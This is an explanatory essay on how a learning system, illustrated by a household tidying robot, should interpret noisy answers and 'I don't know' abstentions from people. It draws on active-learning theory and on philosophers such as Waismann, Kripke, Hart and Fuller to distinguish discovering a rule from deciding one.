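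Later research is somewhat more encouraging. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, proved that under this general type of noise, active learning eventually always needs fewer labels than learning from random cases, for any family of rules of limited complexity. In some settings, noise increases the relative benefit of choosing questions. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. It needed 563 when questions were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a method that looks ahead to how answers would change the boundary. Adding noise raised all these numbers but widened the gap between random and chosen questions. This result doesn't contradict Castro and Nowak, whose rates describe what happens as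 the number of labels becomes very large.

Excess error gives little weight to mistakes near the boundary, which is reasonable for newspapers. If the owner is almost indifferent about whether a ten-day-old newspaper stays, the robot can leave it or remove it. Excess error would be a poor measure if the owner found a case hard to judge but one of the answers led to a fire.

### Where the estimate of reliability comes from

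Every calculation in this section requires an estimate of how reliable the person is, and a bad estimate can do more harm than none. Suppose the robot has asked 200 questions about clear photographs and found that the owner is right 95% of the time. It then applies the same figure to a question about a grey smear, although the owner's real accuracy on smears is 60%. One answer should change the odds between two rules by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but the robot changes them by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. After three wrong answers about similar smears, the robot's odds for the intended rule over its rival have fallen by a factor of nearly 7,000.

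Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately it models the human, and suggest learning a separate model for each user. A more basic difficulty is the term H(answer | h), the uncertainty the person would have about the answer if they followed hypothesis h. The standard choice model computes this term from the hypotheses, and predicts that a question will be easy whenever each hypothesis strongly favours one answer. The formula therefore rates a question about the bottle-top sculpture as easy and very informative, although the owner has never decided what to do with such a thing.

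Designers can instead measure directly how easy questions are to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed the picture, and ranked the object's visual attributes by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. The robot uses the results to decide which attributes to ask about. The survey covered only books, drinks, trash cans, treats, toys and cups, whose attributes people can rank from experience. But a learner that constructs its own questions will often ask about things nobody has seen before.

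Measuring accuracy on strange inputs takes many questions. A designer needs about 370 questions with known answers to estimate an accuracy of around 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is far more than most owners would put up with, and it covers only one kind of strange input.

A cautious designer could assume that people are guessing about anything unfamiliar until there is evidence otherwise. An assumed accuracy of 50% makes the information gain zero, so the robot would never ask about a smear or the runaway train, and would never discover that people can read the train picture easily. The robot could partly fix this by asking a few questions about unfamiliar pictures with known answers, such as a rendered ring on the floor of a house it has never visited. The answers would show whether the owner can read rendered pictures, but not whether the owner has a view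 about the sculpture, because that question has no correct answer for the robot to check against.

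## Accepting "I don't know" as an answer

An owner who has never decided what to do with the bottle-top sculpture could tell the robot so, but this helps only if the robot accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Researchers call this answer an abstention and often write it as ⊥, the symbol a KWIK learner outputs when its hypotheses disagree.

A learner gets more information when the owner abstains than when the owner guesses. Suppose a question splits the hypotheses evenly, and the owner knows the answer to half of such questions. If the owner abstains on the rest, the average question yields 0.5 bits. If the owner guesses instead, 75% of the answers are right, but the average question yields only 0.19 bits because the learner has no way to separate the guesses from the answers the owner knew.

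A designer who lets people answer "I don't know" has to decide what the learner may infer from that answer and how the final rule should treat the cases the person declined to judge. Both decisions depend on why people abstain, and the formal models make very different assumptions about that.

### Random gaps and worst-case gaps

Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, assume that a biased coin toss for each possible case determines whether a teacher can answer. If not, the teacher says "I don't know" every time the learner asks about that case. All other answers are correct. In their example, a teacher has to say whether "running" is a verb in "Tom is running back for his school football team". Tom may be running back to the field or playing the position of running back, and asking again won't settle which.

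They studied rules that list alternative conditions, as in the work on local queries, but here a property can only count in favour of removal. The learner starts with an item the owner wants removed and takes away one property at a time. If the owner still says "remove", that property was unnecessary. An answer of "I don't know" blocks this procedure, so the learner also tries taking away two or three properties together.

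Suppose an item has three unnecessary properties left, and the learner takes away up to two at a time. This gives six possible items. The owner wants all six removed, so a single "remove" is enough to make progress. If the owner abstains on half of all cases, the chance of abstaining on all six is 1 in 64. With four unnecessary properties and up to three taken away at a time, there are 14 items, and the chance of abstaining on all of them is 1 in 16,384.

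Angluin and Slonim proved that the expected number of queries needed to learn a rule with m alternative conditions and n properties grows only in proportion to mn², even if the teacher abstains half the time. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Eiron, 2002) showed that learning stays efficient even if the teacher answers only, say, one query in n².

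Both results also rely on equivalence queries always getting correct answers, which Angluin had doubted a human expert could give. Angluin and Slonim justify these queries by imagining a learner that predicts one case after another and finds out from events whenever it is wrong. The robot would therefore fill the gaps in the owner's answers by acting and waiting for complaints. That is acceptable for newspapers, but the owner may not complain about a ring until it is gone.

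They conceded that teachers would more realistically be unsure near the border of a concept, but found random gaps much easier to analyse. Angluin and colleagues later assumed the worst case. In their limited membership queries, an adversary chooses which cases get a persistent "I don't know", within a bound on the number and length of those cases. This covers every possible pattern of gaps, including gaps along the border, but the learner can tolerate far fewer of them.

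For example, suppose there are 20 properties, and the owner wants an item removed only if it has all of a certain 18. If the owner answers every question, the learner can identify those 18 with 21 questions. Now suppose the owner abstains on the item that has all 20 properties and on each of the 20 items that lack exactly one. The owner will then say "remove" only about the item that lacks exactly the two unnecessary properties. There are 190 possible pairs, so after these 21 abstentions the learner may still need 189 answers. If the rule requires 17 properties and the owner also abstains on every item that lacks exactly two, there are 211 abstentions and the learner may need 1,139 answers.

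Any method that identifies the rule despite persistent wrong answers also works with abstentions, because the learner can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary yes or no. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse is true.

### Strict and nonstrict correctness

Angluin and colleagues define two standards for the learner's final rule. A strictly correct rule matches the intended rule on every case, while a nonstrictly correct rule has to match it only where the person doesn't abstain, and may classify all other cases arbitrarily. They regard cases a person can't be sure about, such as a blur between a 5 and a 7, as the borderline of the concept, where classification is "irrelevant or meaningless".

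They also prove that when correct equivalence queries are available, a learner can reach one standard efficiently whenever it can reach the other. The choice between the two therefore depends mainly on what an abstention means.

They have a good argument about the blur itself, because nobody wrote it and so there is no fact about which digit it is. A scrawl on an envelope may look equally ambiguous, but its writer meant one digit, and a sorting machine that picks the other will send the letter to the wrong town. The person who abstained on the scrawl lacked information about a question that has an answer.

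Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, tolerate bad answers near the boundary for a different reason. They assume that real cases don't fall there, so arbitrary classifications in that region do no harm. They extended one of Baum's algorithms so that it can learn a region bounded by two hyperplanes even if people give wrong answers close to them. The assumption is reasonable for a system that faces ordinary cases, but many disambiguation queries are meant to prepare a system for unusual ones.

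A nonstrictly correct rule can be dangerous when a system has to act on a case where the user abstained. Suppose the owner says "I don't know" about the sculpture, and the robot's final rule happens to classify it as rubbish. The robot meets the nonstrict standard but throws away a friend's gift, even though "I don't know" didn't mean that the owner wouldn't mind losing it.

Comparing how bad the two mistakes would be can help the robot choose. If throwing away something wanted is 100 times as bad as leaving rubbish where it is, the robot should remove an object only if it is more than 99% certain that the owner would want it gone. An answer of "I don't know" gives the robot far less certainty than that, so it should leave the sculpture alone.

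Accepting "I don't know" works because leaving things alone usually does little harm and can be undone. The runaway-train example has no such option, because doing nothing keeps the train on its current track, which is one of the two actions the rules disagree about. If the people who trained the system abstained on that case, the nonstrict standard permits either action. Someone has to choose a default in advance, or keep the system out of situations where it would need one.

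### Learning where the person abstains

A learner can also treat the person's abstentions as part of what it has to learn. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner must learn both what the teacher knows and where the gaps in that knowledge are. The target has three values: yes, no and "I don't know".

The teacher isn't allowed to answer "I don't know" to a question if their other answers imply the answer. For example, an owner whose rule is an age limit and who wants ten-day-old newspapers removed can't say "I don't know" about a twelve-day-old one.

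Angluin and colleagues explain that a set of ordinary rules can represent this kind of target. The teacher answers when all the rules agree and abstains when they don't. Suppose the owner hasn't decided whether to remove newspapers at 7, 8, 9 or 10 days old. All four rules leave a six-day-old newspaper and remove a ten-day-old one, so the owner can answer questions about those. The rules disagree about newspapers that are 7, 8 or 9 days old, so the owner abstains. The KWIK learner also abstains when there is disagreement, but the disagreement is among its own hypotheses about the owner rather than among rules the owner could accept.

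With this, the robot can remove newspapers that are at least ten days old, and leave or ask about those in the gap. Two numbers describe the gap however many newspapers fall inside it, but in the adversarial model each of those newspapers would count separately towards the bound.

Frazier and colleagues show that such learning is possible for lists of conditions like those above and for boxes in several dimensions, which specify a range for each measurement. Gaps make some other rules much harder to learn. Combinations of certain if-then rules, called Horn clauses, become as hard to learn as unrestricted lists of alternative conditions, which are notoriously difficult.

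The consistency requirement may also be too demanding for people. An owner might say "remove" about a nine-day-old newspaper and "I don't know" about a ten-day-old one, perhaps because the second picture showed a half-finished crossword. A learner that requires consistency cannot represent these answers unless it also treats the crossword as a property.

### When abstentions reveal the boundary

If people abstain mostly near the boundary, their abstentions help locate it. Suppose newspapers are placed on a scale by age, from 0 (today's paper) to 1 (twenty days old). The owner wants papers below 0.5 left in place and those above it removed. The owner abstains between 0.45 and 0.55, or from 9 to 11 days, and answers correctly everywhere else. The learner uses bisection to find the lower end of that range.

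| Question | Answer | Where the lower end of the gap must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | I don't know | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | leave | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | leave | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | leave | 0.4375 to 0.5 |
| 0.46875 | I don't know | 0.4375 to 0.46875 |
| 0.453125 | I don't know | 0.4375 to 0.453125 |

Four more questions locate the lower end to within 0.001, and another nine locate the upper end to the same precision, for a total of 19. The middle of the gap is 0.5, the correct limit. If the owner had guessed inside the gap instead of abstaining, ordinary bisection would have stopped at an arbitrary point between 0.45 and 0.55. The learner would have treated that point as accurate to within 0.001 and would not have detected the gap.

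If the owner is equally likely to abstain at every age, an abstention carries no information about the limit. Every hypothesis gives "I don't know" the same probability, so the odds between them stay the same. The learner still learns from the questions the owner does answer, but at an abstention rate of 68% it needs about three times as many questions as it would if the owner always answered.

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) works out what a learner can gain between these extremes. Its first condition is that the person is at least as likely to abstain on a case as on any case farther from the boundary, on either side. In the newspaper example, this symmetry justifies placing the limit in the middle of the gap. But a more cautious owner might abstain on anything from 9 to 14 days, because nobody can get a newspaper back once it has gone, and yet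 choose a limit of 10 days if pressed. The learner would then wrongly set the limit at 11.5 days, the middle of that gap.

The flat abstention rate satisfies this first condition, so it isn't enough to make abstentions informative. Yan and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, that the abstention rate keeps rising as cases approach the boundary. If f(Δ) is the probability that the person answers at distance Δ from the boundary, then for some fixed c between 0 and 1,

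f(b) ≤ (1 − c) f(a) whenever b ≤ ⅔a.

Moving a third of the way towards the boundary must therefore always reduce the answer rate by at least a fixed proportion. This holds, for example, if f(Δ) = √Δ. The person then answers 30% of questions at a distance of 0.09, 10% at 0.01 and 1% at 0.0001.

Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly asks about the points one quarter, halfway and three quarters of the way along it. If the person answers significantly more often at the quarter point than at the halfway point, the boundary can't lie in the first quarter, because the quarter point would then be closer to it and the person would answer less often there. The algorithm discards that quarter and repeats the process on the rest. It does the same at the other end, and it can also discard a quarter when the answers are clearly mostly yes or mostly no.

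With f(Δ) = √Δ, the number of queries needed to locate the boundary to within ε grows as 1/√ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner can look only at how often the person answered and ignore whether they said "leave" or "remove". If it had to rely on the yes-or-no answers instead, and these became steadily less reliable near the boundary (κ = 2 in Castro and Nowak's notation), the number of queries would grow as 1/ε^2.5. For ε = 0.01, the two expressions equal 10 and 100,000, before constant factors.

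The newspaper gap doesn't satisfy the stricter condition, because the owner's answer rate is 100% outside the gap and zero inside it. The algorithm would eventually place all three of its points inside the gap and receive only abstentions. Yet the simple search for the gap's two ends still works. The condition guarantees that the three-point algorithm will succeed, but abstentions can be informative even when it doesn't hold.

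Yan and colleagues conclude that abstentions are easier to learn from than noisy labels because, unlike noisy labels, they never mislead the learner. This is true if the person abstains for the reasons their model assumes. But suppose the robot photographs older newspapers in an unlit hallway, and the owner abstains on most pictures of fifteen-day-old newspapers because the pictures are too dark. A learner that treats abstentions as a sign of being close to the limit would move its estimate of the limit towards fifteen days, even though every answer was honest.

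Yan and colleagues also treat repeated answers about the same point as independent. If the owner's abstentions are persistent, the learner instead has to ask about many newspapers of nearly the same age, as it would with persistent mistakes.

### People who decide after seeing more cases

An owner who abstains today may be able to answer later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. The work is easy until a page about basketball jerseys appears, and the person abstains because they can't decide whether it counts. After seeing several similar pages, the person suddenly settles how to treat all of them.

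Huang and colleagues base this on a 2014 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people an interface that let them put off such decisions. People sorting pages about cooking decided separately on cooking supplies and culinary services, and those sorting pages about travel decided separately on photography, rental cars and medical tourism. Seeing several similar cases seems to have led them to decide, which is encouraging for designers because an abstention need not be final.

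In the model, the person knows how to label some cases but not those in one or more unknown regions, such as pages about jerseys. Each new query from an unknown region has a probability β of triggering an epiphany, after which the person can label everything in that region and never changes their mind. Only new cases can trigger an epiphany, since otherwise the learner could force a decision by showing the same page repeatedly.

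The waiting time follows directly. The chance that m questions about a region pass without an epiphany is (1 − β)^m, and the average wait is 1/β questions. If β is 1/20, the average is 20, but the learner needs 86 questions to bring the chance of still having no decision down to about 1.2%. Huang and colleagues prove that, with one unknown region and a permitted failure probability of δ, the learner needs at most

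(3/β) ln(4/δ)

queries on top of those needed to learn the whole rule from a perfect oracle and to learn it separately on the cases the person already knows. For β = 1/20 and δ = 5%, the added cost is about 263 queries. This is larger than 86 partly because the learner also asks about other cases while it waits.

Often the learner doesn't need to wait. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a limit at 0.5, with a permitted error of 5%. When the unknown region ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of extra queries rose almost in proportion to 1/β, because the learner couldn't find the limit without the person's decision. When the region ran from 0.7 to 0.9, β made almost no difference, because the learner soon established that the limit was lower and stopped asking about the region.

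They found the same pattern when a learner distinguished handwritten 5s from all other digits. If the simulated person was initially unsure about 3s, which look similar to 5s, active learning with a low β needed as many labels as learning from random examples. At the lowest values of β, neither method reached the target of 4% error within 13,000 queries. If the person was unsure about 1s instead, active learning remained far better at every value of β. A designer can therefore ignore many abstentions, but a learner that seeks out disagreement will keep querying the examples where abstentions matter.

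The robot's owner will not answer 86 questions about sculptures, but Huang and colleagues suggest that a learner might speed up the decision by showing a screen of unlabelled cases at once. The robot could show the sculpture beside a lamp made from a wine bottle, a child's collage of sweet wrappers and a pile of bottle tops, and ask about them together. The owner might then notice that what matters is whether somebody made the object on purpose.

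The assumption that an epiphany is irreversible is harder to accept. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may later doubt their labels. Their model also assumes that a correct label existed before the person settled on it. In the sculpture example, the epiphany could equally be the moment when the owner adds something new to the rule, and what the owner adds might depend on the order in which the robot showed the objects.

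### Three reasons for one answer

The examples in these papers involve three different difficulties, although the learner receives the same symbol for each.

| Why the person abstains | Example from the papers | Example in the house | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't see what the case is | A blur midway between a 5 and a 7 | A grey smear on a brown surface | A better picture |
| They lack a relevant fact | "Running" in the sentence about Tom | A sealed envelope that may contain a cheque | The missing fact |
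| They haven't decided | A web page about basketball jerseys | The bottle-top sculpture | Similar cases, or time to think |

A learner that confuses these reasons will ask unhelpful questions. A sharper picture of the sculpture won't help the owner decide about it, and twenty more smears won't make the answer clear. The table also shows that the nonstrict standard is least appropriate when the question has a definite answer that the owner doesn't know. The envelope either contains a cheque or it doesn't, so throwing it away may be a clear mistake even though the owner abstained.

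The first difficulty is common with generated images. It led Zhu and Bento's labelers to skip generated animals they couldn't distinguish. Yan and colleagues mention computer-vision research on learners that let annotators abstain, including a 2015 paper by Käding and colleagues on images that people can't name, but note that these methods lack theoretical guarantees.

When a question offers two options, people may also abstain because they find it hard to choose between them. A learner can model this by assuming that a person declines whenever the options' rewards differ by less than some threshold. In the earlier example of a robot reaching for a plate at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, suppose instead that the person makes no mistakes and declines to choose if the rewards differ by less than 1.

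If the robot offers 4.9 and 5.1, the rewards never differ by more than 0.2, so everyone declines and the robot learns nothing. If it offers 2.5 and 7.5, only someone who prefers a speed between 4.5 and 5.5 will decline. That is a tenth of the range, so "I can't choose" provides 3.3 bits of information, while either definite answer provides about 1.2. Declining can therefore be the most informative answer, as long as the robot knows why the person declined. If the video didn't load and the robot mistook this for indecision, it would rule out nine tenths of the possible speeds for no reason.

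Indecision can have causes other than a small difference in reward. Someone might decline to choose between two ways of diverting the runaway train because both seem equally bad, or because no comparison between them seems acceptable. To distinguish these cases, the robot could improve one option slightly, for example by making an injury less severe. Someone who found the options exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, but someone who rejected the comparison will probably still decline.

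People also differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. One owner may abstain below 95% confidence and another only below 55%, so two owners who abstain equally often may not be equally unsure. A designer can make the threshold explicit with a scoring rule. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns nothing, a person maximizes their expected points by answering only when their confidence exceeds k/(k + 1). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. Scoring requires a known correct answer, but the designer can state the threshold in words without one: "Please answer only if you'd expect to be right nine times out of ten."

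Separate buttons for "I can't tell what this is", "I'd need to know more" and "I haven't decided" would preserve much of the information that a single button loses, but people won't always know which one applies. Someone who sees the grey smear as a crumpled napkin may press "I haven't decided" without realizing that the picture is the problem. The robot can check by asking the owner to describe the object before asking what to do with it, and then asking what further information would help them decide. If the owner describes the sculpture accurately, can't think of anything else they would need to know, and still can't answer, they probably haven't decided.

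## Whether a person's rule already covers an unforeseen case

Suppose the owner thinks about the bottle-top sculpture for a while and then tells the robot to leave it. The answer may already have been part of the owner's rule, or the owner may have just decided it. The robot receives the same words either way. If it eliminates every hypothesis that predicted "remove", it assumes that the answer was already part of the rule.

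Whether the owner had thought of a case before doesn't settle whether their rule covers it. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses an example that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asked to "show the children a game" teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that this wasn't the sort of game they meant. The objection seems fair, even though the speaker had probably never thought of dice. Hart accepts that people in this position often say "that's what I meant all along", and that calling their answer a mere decision may misdescribe it. Similarly, the robot's owner wasn't thinking of rings while picking up wrappers, but never meant the robot to throw away the one on the floor.

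### Open texture

In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that our rules for using most words don't cover every possible case. He imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and our past use of "cat" doesn't determine which. Waismann called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture".

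Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over ordinary piles of sand, and they could remove the doubt by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" causes no such hesitation, but nobody has decided what to call a metal that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. A chemist could add a rule about radiation, but other surprises would still be possible. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can cover all possible situations because we cannot envisage them all. Angluin's poker hands raise neither problem, but the character halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a vague case. The sculpture is closer to the radioactive gold, since the owner applied "rubbish" without difficulty until the sculpture appeared.

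In a related remark, Wittgenstein wrote in §142 of his *Philosophical Investigations* that the use of a word is clearly laid down only for normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. He added that we could hardly go on pricing cheese by weight if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Searching the old practice for the correct price would then be pointless, because the practice depended on cheese keeping its weight.

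Ben-Yami (2025) traces Waismann's idea back to Wittgenstein and criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. A designer needs to separate them too, since the sealed envelope case is about knowledge and the sculpture case is about meaning.

### What far-fetched cases can reveal

Jerry Fodor, in *On Knowing What We Would Say* (1964), doubted that people can say in advance how they would describe a situation that overturns their beliefs. To know what we would call the giant cat, we would have to know what biologists would discover about it and which theory we would then accept. Knowing how to use the word "cat" doesn't enable anyone to predict that. On this argument, a person can sincerely answer a query about a strange case and still be wrong about what they would say if it came up.

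In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes objected to far-fetched cases about persons, such as philosophers' stories about someone who splits in two like an amoeba. She wanted to know how often this would happen, whether people could predict or prevent it, and what would become of marriage in such a world, details that the stories left out. She thought a thought experiment is informative only if we know what stays the same when one thing changes. She recommended studying real puzzling cases instead, such as patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Generated queries can easily omit background in the same way. A picture of the sculpture on a bare floor doesn't show who made it or whether the maker still visits, so two people may imagine different backgrounds and answer different questions.

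Derek Parfit defended such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in your body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica. We must then decide whether you have travelled or died. W. V. Quine had objected that words have no logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. Parfit replied that this criticism might be justified if we had no reactions to these cases, but most of us have strong ones. He held that these reactions are beliefs about ourselves, not about the word "person", so the cases show us what we think our survival involves.

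This is a good defence of asking strange questions, since a strong reaction is evidence of a belief. But Parfit didn't conclude that the belief must be right, or that every case has an answer. He imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells, so that the person at the far end resembles Greta Garbo. He argued that in the middle cases, whether the resulting person would be him is an empty question, however strongly we feel that it must have an answer. A designer can therefore use far-fetched queries to find out what people believe, but a confident answer doesn't show that their rule already covered the case.

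### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) extends the doubt from strange cases to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" they have always meant a different function, called quus. In the notation of Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, it is

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

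| Question | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The two functions agree on all 57² = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Both are therefore in the version space, and "What is 68 + 57?" is a disambiguation query. The question is easy to read, and the person answers it at once.

The answer 125 eliminates quus but not all similar rules. Among the rules that add two numbers if both are below some limit k and otherwise give 5, it rules out the limits from 57 to 68 and leaves every limit from 69 upwards. No finite number of answers eliminates all of these rules. A practical learner would prefer plus because it is simpler. Kripke argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only once we know what they are hypotheses about. He wanted to know what fact about the person would make "they meant plus" true.

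The present answer can't be that fact, because the sceptic accepts that the person says 125 now. Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the sceptic asks what makes the person so sure they meant plus in the past. If they had meant quus, answering 125 would be a change of rule, even though it felt like carrying on as before. They never gave themselves an instruction about 68 and 57 in particular. They might reply that they learned a general method of counting out two heaps, combining them and counting the result. The sceptic can then say that by "count" they meant "quount", which gives 5 if either original heap had 57 or more items.

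A natural reply appeals to dispositions. Yesterday the person was already disposed to say 125 if asked, even though nobody asked. On this view, meaning plus consisted in having that disposition. Designers of queries will find this attractive, because a query measures that kind of disposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems that Kripke raised for this view: finitude, systematic errors and the normative character of meaning.

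Addition applies to numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them. We don't know what a person would answer if they had a much larger brain, so we can't say that they would give the right sum. If we stipulate that they would carry out their original intention, we have assumed what we were trying to explain.

People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If their dispositions fixed what they meant, they would have meant some other function, for which 115 is the right answer. We would normally say that they meant addition and got it wrong. Finally, a disposition determines only what a person will answer, not what they should answer given what they meant.

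The problem of systematic errors matters most for queries. An owner might keep approving the removal of batteries without knowing that the robot crushes them. If the rule were whatever the owner is disposed to say, those approvals could not be mistaken. A designer can instead define the rule as what the owner would say after learning the facts, but then has to decide which facts and corrections count.

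Kripke's argument leads to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls a "sceptical solution", which stops looking for a fact inside the individual and looks instead at when a community accepts that someone has followed a rule. Designers don't have to accept this. If nothing made plus the intended rule, nothing would make any rule the intended one, and asking about the ring would be as hopeless as asking about the sculpture. But the argument shows that neither a good fit with past use nor a feeling of certainty proves that an answer was already part of the rule.

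### How the order of questions could fix the rule

Mark Wilson gave a less radical example in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). The people of a remote island speak a dialect of English and have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, a plane flies in and lands, and the islanders call it a great silver bird. They go on using "bird" for planes and think they are using the word as they always have. In the other version, the plane comes down unseen in the jungle, and the islanders find it months later and call it a great silver house. When they then see a plane in the air, they consider it a flying house and deny that it is a bird.

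The islanders are the same in both versions until the plane arrives, so their earlier use of "bird" can't have settled whether it included aeroplanes. Their dispositions don't settle it either, because they would have said "bird" if they had first seen a plane flying and "house" if they had first found one on the ground.

A learner that chooses the order of its questions could affect its user in the same way. Suppose a robot's owner treats each new object like the most similar one they have already decided on. Suppose also that a scale runs from 0 (remove), where a sweet wrapper sits, to 1 (leave), where a ring sits. The robot asks about three objects in between, starting from either end.

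| Object | Position | Answer if the jar comes first | Answer if the lamp comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar of old bottle tops | 0.45 | remove, like the wrapper | leave, like the sculpture |
| Bottle-top sculpture | 0.60 | remove, like the jar | leave, like the lamp |
| Lamp made from a wine bottle | 0.75 | remove, like the sculpture | leave, like the ring |

The owner uses the same method and starting examples, but all three answers change with the order. If the robot had asked three identical owners about one object each, they would have answered "remove" for the jar and "leave" for the other two.

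Repeating the questions afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because the owner now has precedents and will follow them. The robot would record a consistent rule that its own questions had helped to create. Experiments on how judgments change can test whether real people are this easy to steer, but the example shows that a person can answer consistently without having had a rule beforehand.

### No vehicles in the park

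Legislators also have to write rules for cases they haven't seen. In Hart's best-known example, a rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the rule doesn't dictate.

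In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart explained why a rule may not settle an unforeseen case. The chapter begins with a child who watches his father take off his hat in church. From the example alone, the child can't tell whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he moved, or whether he put the hat under the seat. The rule "Every man must take off his hat" removes these doubts, but verbal rules also leave some cases unsettled. Rule-makers don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and their aims are indeterminate because they haven't weighed them against each other in the cases they didn't foresee.

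When the legislators banned cars from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They didn't choose between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had raised the question. When a child arrives with one, someone has to weigh the two, and doing so makes the aim of the rule more definite. We might be certain that a toy car is a vehicle and still not have decided whether to allow it. Hart also calls this open texture, although Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against extending Hart's notion to the stricter matters that concerned Waismann.

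Hart criticized judges who avoid this choice by picking out features of the clear cases and applying them mechanically. If a vehicle is anything that travels on land, carries a person and propels itself, the rule bans the electric toy car and allows bicycles, whether or not anyone wants that result. Such a judge settles future issues "in advance, but also in the dark". A learner that extrapolates from its examples without asking does the same. But Hart also thought people could weigh some interests properly only when an actual case brought them into conflict, which counts against asking too early. This is uncomfortable for alignment researchers, who want answers before a system can do any damage. He did think we can settle some matters in advance, such as whether to prohibit killing, because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life.

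Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose often decides new cases, and that even easy cases depend on it. Suppose some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not at all clear that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the example challenges Hart's idea that language alone fixes a core, but leaves his account of the penumbra largely untouched.

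In another of Fuller's examples, a law fines people for sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes off sitting upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another settles down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept. Fuller suggests that a judge could still be faithful to the law while fining only the second, because its evident purpose is to stop people from using the station as a bedroom.

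Fuller's explanation of why cars are an easy case under a rule against vehicles in a park suggests a way to tell whether someone is discovering what their rule already covers or deciding something new. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect pedestrians, so we don't need to know which purpose the legislators had.

| Object | If the rule is for quiet | If the rule is for safety |
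|---|---|---|
| Noisy car | keep out | keep out |
| Truck fixed to a pedestal | allow | allow |
| Fast, silent toy car | allow | keep out |

The rule's purposes settle the first two cases, even if nobody foresaw the truck. The toy car remains undecided until someone says whether quiet or safety matters more. The truck would be undecided too if the rule might also have been meant to keep the park attractive, which residents who find the memorial ugly could argue.

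The same comparison works for the robot, provided its hypotheses aren't confused with the owner's purposes. The robot's hypotheses differ on what to do with the ring, but none of the owner's purposes in tidying calls for throwing it away, so the answer is a discovery. The hypotheses also differ on the sculpture, but here the owner's wish for a clear floor conflicts with the wish to keep what a friend has made. If the owner has never ranked these wishes, the answer is a decision.

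Hart accepted that an answer sometimes feels like the only natural continuation of a rule, but he thought this was rare in law, where several alternatives are usually almost equally attractive. This probably happens more often in a house, since people seldom go to court over easy cases. But a learner that searches for disagreement also selects hard cases. Fuller thought that people often discover and decide a rule's meaning at the same time. He wrote that imaginary cases help us discern the thinking behind a statute, and that we also "inevitably help to create" that thinking as we try to make it coherent.

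### Checking a discovery and justifying a decision

An answer that reports an earlier intention can be false. An owner might say "I always meant to keep newspapers for a week" after years of throwing them out on the third day. The robot could check the claim against old instructions, past behaviour or what the owner told other people. A decision made today makes no claim about the past, so it can't be false in this way, though it can still be bad or one that the person had no right to make.

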